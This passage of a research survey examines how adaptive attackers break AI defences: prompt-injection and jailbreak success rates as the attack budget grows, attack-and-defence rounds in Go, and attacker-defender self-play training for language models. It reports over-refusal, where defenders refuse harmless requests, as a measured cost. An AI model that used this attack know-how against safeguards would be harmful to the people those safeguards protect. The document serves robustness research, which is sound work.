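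The comparison between people and software also produced a false plateau, as experiments with Go programs have. The automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search broke 69% within 800 queries, while the people together broke all of them. A developer using only the search would have seen its success rate level off and concluded that nearly a third of the scenarios were safe.

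Human ingenuity is only part of the explanation. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, the participants had many independent starts on each scenario, while the search had one. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search significantly.

### How success grows with more attempts

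*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much attackers gain from trying again. In its 21 scenarios, a model does a job such as reviewing code or assessing a vendor, and the attacker controls part of what it reads. The attacker wins if the model's output breaks a specified rule, for example by revealing a password. Three models each attacked all three, including themselves, in five contests per scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per contest and could learn from earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time.

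| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Counting only the first attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. With 15 attempts, attackers won 7.9% to 16.8% of contests, and the overall rate was still rising at the last attempt. In a conference abstract on the same benchmark, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

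The Opus results include another apparent plateau. The number of successful attacks rose only from 12 to 13 out of 315 between the third and fifth attempts, but it had reached 23 by the tenth.

The measured rate also depended on which model was attacking. GPT-5.4 beat Opus in 2.9% of contests, while Opus beat itself in 14.3%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but they used three times as many contests.

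Newer models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using mostly prompt injections found on real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 31% to 95%.

The fixed attacks didn't rank the agents correctly. They succeeded at similar rates against GPT-5.5 (0.49%) and Kimi K2 (0.59%), but the adaptive attacker broke 65% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5 was four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 to the fixed attacks but about half as vulnerable to the adaptive ones.

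### What a run of failures shows

Even a test in which every attack fails leaves room for some to succeed. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three: if *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 failures and no successes, a developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 failures.

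The rule of three bounds the success rate only for the kind of attacker tested. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory of its earlier attempts, and it lost all 36 contests. The rule puts that attacker's success rate below 8.3%, and the more cautious formula the researchers used puts it below 9.6%. With the same scenarios, models and number of attempts, an attacker that could remember won 13 of 36 contests (36%), far above both bounds.

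The attempts also have to be independent. If an attacker tries 300 rewordings of one idea, and the idea can't work, the 300 failures are little more evidence than one. To learn about attackers in general, a developer has to count attackers rather than attempts. If ten independently trained attackers all fail, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of attackers trained that way would succeed, however many attempts each one made.

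### A test of convergence

A developer who thinks the loop has settled could freeze the system and set the pass criteria before testing it. The developer would then train ten new attackers from different starting points, double their budget three times, rerun every stored attack, and check how the system treats honest users. If the new attackers' success rate stayed below the chosen limit through all three doublings, no stored attack worked, and service to honest users had not worsened, the developer could reasonably claim convergence against attackers of that kind and budget.

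The attackers have to be new because an attacker trained alongside the defence may have settled on a few methods that the defence already resists. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares prompt-injection attackers by how many of 34 catalogued techniques each could make work. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the most successful attacker broke 84% of scenarios using 21 techniques, but a single technique appeared in more than 99% of its successes. Another attacker broke only 43% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. A patch that stopped the first attacker's main technique could sharply cut its success rate while leaving many other techniques working.

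Training against such a narrow attacker can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The new attackers therefore need different methods as well as different random starting points.

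Doubling the budget matters because a long tail of rare holes, like the one in software, looks like convergence on a graph of discoveries per attempt. A developer who compares the discoveries from one doubling with those from the next can see that they are not running out.

One failed rerun doesn't show that a patch has stopped an old attack, because language models don't always respond the same way to the same prompt. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the same model, and only 67% of the replays succeeded. If replays are independent, an attack that works two-thirds of the time fails three times in a row about 4% of the time. For Opus, 44% of replays succeeded, so reaching similar confidence takes about six replays.

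A system could pass all these attack tests by refusing every request, so the developer also has to measure the effect on honest users. PIGuard had the lowest adaptive success rate of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but adding it to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to detect prompt injections, it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector trained for the job flagged 1% to 7%.

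Some patches seem to have little effect on honest users. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling models to distrust later additions that contradicted their original material. Attack success fell from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. In a small check with ordinary requests, the models gave helpful answers to 22 of 30 before the change and 23 of 30 after. The patch was also narrow, stopping every attack in two scenarios but making no difference in a third.

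The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance because repeated testing eventually produces a clean result by luck. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the patches do nothing. A batch of 300 attempts then has about a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks. A developer who patches and retests up to 20 times, stopping at the first clean batch, has a 63% chance of wrongly announcing that the patches worked. If the developer commits to at most 20 tests of 600 attempts each, the chance of a false announcement falls to about 5%.

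### Whether strong attackers make every defence look bad

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have large amounts of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. A developer might object that testing against an attacker with unlimited resources reveals nothing, since such an attacker will break any defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, but only if breaking it needs more computation than current technology can supply, which rules out a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

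In practice, their attackers needed far less than that, so these defences failed against quite modest attackers. Across the combinations of model and prompt-injection defence they searched, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios that the search never broke.

Adaptive attackers don't always do much better than fixed ones. Damianakis and Psounis found that a fixed attack against Claude Haiku 5.5 broke 4 of 97 scenarios. The adaptive attackers they ran on all 97 broke 5 or 6 each, even though some made more than 500 attempts per scenario. Haiku may be much harder to attack, but the attackers may also have got stuck. Two runs of AutoPI with different search strategies broke 6 scenarios each but 7 between them, so each run missed at least one scenario that could be broken.

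A low success rate can also mean that the model isn't capable of what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis check for this by giving Qwen the attacker's task as a user request, up to 50 times. If the model never completes the task, the attack's failure isn't evidence of how strong the defence is.

The objection is stronger when the developer only wants to make attacks too expensive. The attackers in AutoPI know exactly what the user has asked for and can try hundreds of times without penalty, which real attackers rarely can. Damianakis and Psounis therefore say that their results don't estimate the risk in real use. A developer can answer the objection by publishing the success rate at each budget, much as testers of deployed models report the time and money a jailbreak takes. Readers can then look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

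Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks would fail in most of the scenarios, whatever the budget. A flat curve is much more convincing when the developer can explain from the system's design why more effort wouldn't raise it.

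## Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go gives a defender almost every advantage, so it is a good place to look for a find-and-patch loop that converges. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The final version beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to new ones, even though nearly all the attacks were variations on one idea.

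### Why Go favours the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network, which learns mainly from games against itself, with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more search steps per move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that a version from late 2023 needed only 64 to surpass the best humans. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone handicap in his favour and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

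An attacker in Go has at most 362 legal moves per turn, counting a pass, while someone writing to a language model can choose each token from tens of thousands. Go is also exactly zero-sum, and the defender has no honest users to turn away by mistake. Both players see the whole board, so some fixed strategy is always as good as any random mixture, unlike in the two-filter game, where no single filter stops both attacks.

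The researchers also knew which weakness to fix. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although the adversary loses to amateurs. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

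This cyclic attack also works against several other strong Go programs, and human experts can carry it out. The defence is to capture the inner group before the attacker captures the ring around it. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs can do this almost every time.

### Beating old adversaries and losing to new ones

The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position and play unlimited games against a frozen copy, but they had no access to its parameters or gradients. Their own networks had about a million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

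In each round, KataGo first trained against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising. It played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The adversary then trained against the new defender. KataGo became slightly weaker at ordinary play over the nine rounds. With 4,096 search steps each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender.

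With 256 search steps per move, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. But the ninth adversary, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender when the defender used 4,096 steps per move, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computing power as training the final defender, if the defender's total includes KataGo's original training and all the earlier adversaries.

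Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary without access to the first eight defenders, starting from a version of the original adversary saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary found its own form of the attack and won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack, won 91%.

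Giving the defender more search largely stopped both of these new adversaries, whose win rates fell to 4% and 5% at 4,096 steps. It was much less effective against the ninth adversary, whose win rate fell by only 17 percentage points when the defender's search increased sixteenfold. A developer who tested the final defender at 4,096 steps against only the two new adversaries would have thought it nearly safe. Testing against new adversaries is therefore useful, but it can't replace testing against the strongest existing one.

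The nine rounds made some attacks harder. The original adversary had quickly learned to win at high levels of search, but both new adversaries stopped improving before they could do so. At low levels of search, attacking may have become easier. After 500 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), the first new adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 steps of search. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the original KataGo.

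### Three defenders that only looked strong

Tseng and colleagues usually started each adversary against a defender with little search and increased the defender's search as the adversary began to win. The table shows the level of search each adversary reached.

| Round | Cost of defence (GPU-days) | Cost of attack (GPU-days) | Most search steps the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
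| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth adversary beat the defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8, even when they used 4,096 search steps. These defenders had looked robust because their own adversaries did especially badly once the defender had 16 or more search steps. A developer who had stopped after any of these rounds could have reported that the loop had converged.

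These were also the three rounds in which the adversary's training got least far. The researchers ended round 5 because progress was slow, and they gave rounds 6 and 8 fairly small budgets. Round 7 might have produced another false plateau if they had stopped it after 200 million training steps as planned, but the adversary began improving noticeably faster at 190 million, so they let it continue. The original adversary had likewise made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked at high levels of search.

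The ninth adversary improved faster against the last defender than the earlier adversaries had against the three defenders, so those three may have been somewhat harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues think it equally plausible that the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Either way, an adversary's slow progress was poor evidence that no better attack existed.

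### Patches to the public version

KataGo's developer, David Wu, was patching the public version over the same period. From December 2022, 0.08% of its games against itself started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, and researchers trained new ones:

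| KataGo version | Latest cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps | At 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patches | 97% | Not reported |
| May 2023 | 47% | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversaries that had beaten the December version. By May, the 65% win rate in the table had fallen to 3%. But another cyclic adversary won 75% of its games after 293 GPU-days of further training, compared with 1,098 for its predecessor.

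The attackers had also improved, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the patches made KataGo weaker. At 65,536 steps, the 2024 adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the adversary trained to beat that version won 27%.

The December version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recovering. The adversary won 91% of games this way at 512 steps, though far fewer at high levels of search. After the February patch, the adversary won none of 200 games.

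### A large stock of old holes

With at least 16 search steps, each defender typically beat every earlier adversary, and the adversaries typically beat earlier defenders. The nine rounds were therefore not a best-response cycle, in which old attacks would have started working again, as attack A does whenever the developer switches to the B filter. The defenders probably kept beating earlier adversaries because their training data still included games from all previous rounds. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but it had much the same effect as training on an archive of attacks.

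The patches don't seem to have created the holes that later adversaries used, either. The ninth adversary could beat every earlier defender, so its attack would have worked from the beginning. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 steps against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had received different patches. Wu found that older networks also misevaluated positions from the gift attack. KataGo therefore seems to have started with many holes, and nine rounds closed only some of them.

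Go comes close to meeting two of the three conditions for a mistake bound. A correct reply to the cyclic attack exists, although nobody has shown that a network like KataGo's can learn it in every case, and the patches lasted. The defenders did badly on the third condition, which requires each patch to rule out a substantial share of the remaining possibilities. The nine adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A human who knows how to beat one of these variations can almost certainly beat the others, but the defenders had to learn each one largely afresh.

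The defenders generalised to some extent. The first four got steadily better at beating an adversary that none of them had faced, which was trained against the December 2023 version. Later defenders improved no further, and that adversary won only 5% of games against the final one. Against this fixed attack, the loop seemed to have settled after four rounds, with the attack's success rate low. Yet an adversary trained against the final defender won most games at 4,096 steps.

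The closest theoretical model may be Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game, where each new strategy only just beats the previous one. The process eventually ends, but it's impossible to tell from the early rounds how long it will take. The results in Go would look much the same whether convergence took 20 rounds or 20 million.

### Why KataGo doesn't learn the general lesson

Wu suggested that the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. It might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe, and that test might fail on a large ring.

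Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. But a cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 steps, and the original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% at 512 steps.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board. It should have done better there if the problem was that its 16 layers were too few to follow a ring around a full board. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a position that Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

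Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since convolution has apparently been ruled out. A program that plays only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning has little incentive to explore unusual positions, so training may never reveal that its test for safe groups fails on rings.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that self-play can't be the whole explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and played them against the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the purely convolutional network and 24% against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

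The network's design therefore seems to matter, at least against a fixed attack. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, so their result doesn't show how it would fare against an adaptive one. Strong human players probably rarely form such rings, so both kinds of training may include too few of them. That would fit a broader diagnosis by Tseng and colleagues, who blame training that lacks variety and defences that generalise too slowly.

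### What more rounds might do

Nine rounds is a small number, and the attacks could have been more varied. Each adversary started from the previous one, so the defenders faced only one lineage of attacks. Some adversaries were weak, and Tseng and colleagues aren't sure that training against them helped the defenders. The team also ran only one such series, and another might have gone differently.

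Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 used for the defences. Together they used about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo's original training, so ninety rounds at the same average would use about two and a half times as much as that training. Because blocking a known attack takes so little computing, Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, if researchers could find attacks with less computing.

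They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, using methods such as policy-space response oracles, which extend the double oracle algorithm to large games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this method and a related one in a different two-player game. Both generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained adversary still learned to beat each of them in more than half of games.

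KataGo has since changed design, and its strongest network is now a transformer. Its training site announced the first official release to support transformers in July 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries. The site's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they could easily miss a weakness that all the networks share.

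## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Researchers have also trained language models this way, with an attacker learning to write jailbreaks while a defender learns to withstand them. This contest is harder to score than Go because another model usually has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defender can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. Two research groups have proved that a defender at equilibrium would answer every prompt safely, but many attacks still succeed against the defenders they trained.

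### How the two sides learn

In a typical training step, the attacker rewrites a plain harmful request, the defender answers the rewritten version, and a judge model scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, making the attacker's successful rewrites and the defender's safe answers more likely.

Several of these methods use the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm, which compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the attacker rewrites a request four times and only one version succeeds. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Training makes the model more likely to produce versions with positive values and less likely to produce those with negative values, and values further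 from zero have a stronger effect.

If all four versions fail, their scores are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per request, as in *CHASE*, and a hypothetical 0.1% chance of success per attempt, fewer than 1% of requests would produce even one success. An attacker can stop improving because successes have become too rare to learn from, even if much better attacks exist. Partial credit for near misses helps, but only if the judge can recognise them.

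Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. One model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role, and reasons privately before it writes. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker has to disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look suspicious, without changing what either kind asks for. A judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

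### Why an equilibrium would be safe

In the idealised game that Liu and colleagues analyse, a harmful answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns exactly 0. The attacker's payoff is the opposite. They prove by contradiction that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely:

- Suppose some prompt draws a harmful answer from the equilibrium defender.
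- An attacker who sent only that prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as this, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must also be −1.
- A defender who refused everything would earn 0, whatever the attacker sent.
- The defender could therefore gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

Similar reasoning applies when play is only close to equilibrium. Suppose neither side can gain more than 0.01 by changing its strategy alone. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so it must already earn at least −0.01. The attacker could switch to any single prompt, so the defender must average at least −0.02 on every prompt. If refusal is the best answer to a prompt, the defender therefore answers it harmfully at most 2% of the time. But for real models, the amount either side could gain is unknown, so a developer can't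 tell whether this bound applies.

The proof requires a refusal that always counts as safe and an attacker that can send any prompt. But in training, the attacker has to preserve the meaning of its starting request and follow a set format. Liu and colleagues treat these rules as limits on the attacker's strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that obey them. The guarantee also relies on the judge's ratings to define safety, so if the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, the defender can give that kind of answer at equilibrium.

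A defender that answers partly at random can also give harmful answers at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it answers a question about household chemicals helpfully 90% of the time, scoring 0.5, and harmfully 10% of the time, scoring −1. Its average score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. An attacker who can keep the defender's average score at 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, and the defender has no reason to improve its answer to a prompt that nobody sends. But a real attacker who only wanted the harmful answer would probably get it by sending the prompt about ten times.

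Wen and colleagues' method, MAGIC, closes this gap by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind that requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any answer the defender might give must then earn as much as the best one available. Since a refusal earns at least 0, none of these answers can earn less than 0, so none is harmful. Training matches this requirement poorly, because the defender only practises on prompts it receives.

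Liu and colleagues stress that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. During training, their defender's rate of harmless answers levelled off near 100%, which they take as a sign that it was approaching the safe region. But on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, 21% to 54% of attacks still succeeded against the five models they trained. The defender had learned to handle the attacker it trained against, which was much weaker than the one in the theorem.

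Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other, and concluded that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack not used in the training, broke their finished 7-billion-parameter defender on 55% of requests, down from 75% for the original model. A multi-turn attack that tried ten different plans per request succeeded on 85%, down from 95%. In their theorem, no attack works at the equilibrium, so the training can at most have converged against the attacks that their own attacker could produce. *RvB* changes code and filter rules without training any model. In its software experiment, "metric convergence" is a weaker result still, meaning that the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same for three rounds.

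### The defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that the safety theorem allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, for which no answer earns more than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 and can't do better. The attacker can't push that reward below 0 either, so neither side gains by changing alone. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones helpfully, also earns 0 against this attacker, so training on its prompts rewards both defenders equally.

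Subgame perfection rules out the useless defender as long as the judge rewards helpfulness. Answering a harmless request would earn more than 0, so refusing it is not a best response, even if the attacker never sends it.

Liu and colleagues deal with the problem in practice by making the attacker work with harmless requests half the time. Suppose the defender gains 1 point if its response is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful. It also gains 1 point for choosing correctly whether to refuse, and loses 1 for choosing wrongly. Refusing a harmful request then earns 2 points and complying with it loses 2, while answering a harmless request earns 2 and refusing it earns 0. If a request has a probability *h* of being harmful, refusing earns 2*h* on average and answering earns 2 − 4*h*, so the defender should refuse whenever *h* is above one third.

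If an attacker made equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests look exactly alike, the defender's best response would therefore be to refuse them all. The defender's usefulness depends on how well it can tell them apart. Self-RedTeam's version of Llama 3.1 still answered 94% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, but only 53% when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning. They also tested another safety-training method, LLM-LAT, which cut the share of harmless requests answered from 92% to 0.4% on a different test, XSTest.

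Training a defender only on harmful requests makes it refuse more harmless ones. When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker and trained the defender on plain harmful requests, it answered 50% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 97% for the full method.

### One set of parameters or two

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a model playing both sides makes a weak attacker. They show that, to a first approximation, a small update for the defender changes the attacker's objective in proportion to the dot product of the two sides' gradients. When the gradients point in opposite directions, training the defender makes the attacker worse.

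In an extreme version of the *xy* game, one number serves as both *x* and *y*. The attacker's step adds 0.1 times that number and the developer's step subtracts the same amount, so the number never changes. If it starts at 1, it stays there, even though the developer could still gain by lowering *y* alone. Self-RedTeam's two roles are less closely linked because the model receives different instructions for each, but its updates can still partly cancel.

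Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's behaviour. The adapters add about 1% to 3% to the model's size. Updating the defender's adapter does not change the attacker's.

The separate attackers were clearly stronger. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and send them to the original Qwen model. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the separate attacker 35%. At 7 billion, the rates were 9% and 24%. When the researchers set the two methods against each other, the separate attackers broke Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% to 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers broke the separate defenders 6% of the time. These results also depend on the strength of the defenders, so the test against the original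 model is better evidence about the attackers.

The defenders gained less. The table shows how often the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest, a fixed benchmark, succeeded against each model:

| Model size | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| 7 billion | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| 14 billion | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

The remedy helped the smallest model most. That model also kept nearly all of its accuracy on reasoning tests, while Self-RedTeam cut it from 74.5% to 67.1%. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better than the remedy on most safety tests. A stronger attacker in training therefore didn't reliably produce a stronger defender, at least against fixed attacks. Training the adapters was sometimes unstable, and some runs collapsed into producing strings of exclamation marks.

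### A different goal for the attacker

Using separate models still leaves some problems with the attacker's incentives. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. The defender then learns to handle confusing prompts instead of jailbreaks.

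In the AdvGame method, the attacker succeeds only if the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one and answers it helpfully, or mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and steers away from the question. Neither side gains from gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Whether an answer is gibberish depends on both the prompt and the defender, so this change affects how the two sides play, unlike a penalty that depends on only one side's choice.

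Paulus and colleagues prove that a game that isn't zero-sum still has exactly one equilibrium if each side is penalised for moving away from its original model. The penalty gives the defender a single best way to answer each prompt, regardless of how often the attacker sends it. The attacker then has a single best strategy against that defender. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of every answer separately, which a neural network can't do.

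This equilibrium need not be safe. At the defender's optimum, the probability of an answer with reward *R* is proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × e^(*R*/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 point less than a refusal, and the model always gives one or the other. Training to the optimum divides the odds of the harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model complied with a jailbreak half the time, the trained one complies about 0.005% of the time. If a better jailbreak had a 99.99% success rate against the original model, it would still work 31% of the time. A weaker penalty would lower that figure but allow the model to drift further from its original behaviour. The methods of Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues include similar penalties, which their safety theorems leave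 out.

AdvGame also borrows from the learning rules that converge. It scores each attack against the better of two defender answers, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender. It generates the training conversations using running averages of each side's recent parameters, which made training more stable. Averaging can work here because the parameter versions being averaged are only a few steps apart.

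AdvGame's defenders held up well against programs that search for new jailbreaks. One such program, PAIR, succeeded 45% of the time against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 37% against Self-RedTeam's defender and 7% against AdvGame's. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten tries per request, broke the original model on 56% of requests, Self-RedTeam's defender on 41% and AdvGame's on 11%. A gradient-based search that produces unreadable text still succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 23% against Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues left such attacks out of the training because, they argued, a filter can catch them.

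The improvement had a larger downside for Llama 3.1. AdvGame's version answered 70% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the original answered 99%, so part of the improvement in safety came from refusing more requests.

The two groups that trained separate models disagree about how much a learning attacker helps. Paulus and colleagues found that their defender was less safe when they kept the attacker fixed. Wen and colleagues found that a defender trained against a fixed attacker let through fewer WildJailbreak attacks than one trained against a learning attacker (13% compared with 20%), but also answered fewer harmless XSTest requests (81% compared with 95%). A fixed attacker may be easy to resist with a crude rule that also blocks harmless requests.

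### Four measurements of the same method

All four groups tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after Self-RedTeam training, using disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak:

| Tested by | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After the group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | (same) |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
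| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |

Four groups measured attack success rates between 41% and 73% after Self-RedTeam. They used attacks from the same dataset, but their different judges and settings probably explain much of the spread. All four found that Self-RedTeam helped, with relative reductions ranging from 19% to 43%. Because results vary this much between groups, AdvGame's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 75.6% for separate adapters. Relative to the original rate in the same row of the table, AdvGame cut attack success by 88%, MAGIC by 72%, and separate adapters by 16%.

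Changing the judge between rounds could make the results appear to converge when they haven't, or hide convergence that has occurred. To compare rounds, a developer has to rescore the old answers whenever the judge changes.

### Three rounds of CHASE

*CHASE* comes closest to the find-and-patch loop because it runs in distinct rounds. In each round, an attacker learns to beat the current defender, and the researchers then train the defender on the attacks that worked. The defender is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the attacker starts with no examples of jailbreaks.

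The table shows the defender's StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 (no real help) to 1, for each of the five attack methods held out of training. They are averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests:

| Attack method | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
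| PAP | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The shrinking drops in the mean score are weak evidence of the convergence the researchers infer from them, because a score that can't go below zero must eventually fall more slowly. After the second round, the mean was 0.162, so it could not fall by another 0.207, the size of the first drop.

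Three rounds are also too few to show where the score is heading. If each drop is the same fraction of the one before, the mean will level off near 0.08, leaving permanent holes in the defence. But a curve proportional to *t*^(−0.75), where *t* is the round, fits almost as well. Drawn through the first two rounds, it predicts 0.120 for the third, close to the measured 0.115. On that curve, the score would keep falling toward zero for as long as the developer kept patching, reaching about 0.05 after ten rounds and 0.01 after a hundred.

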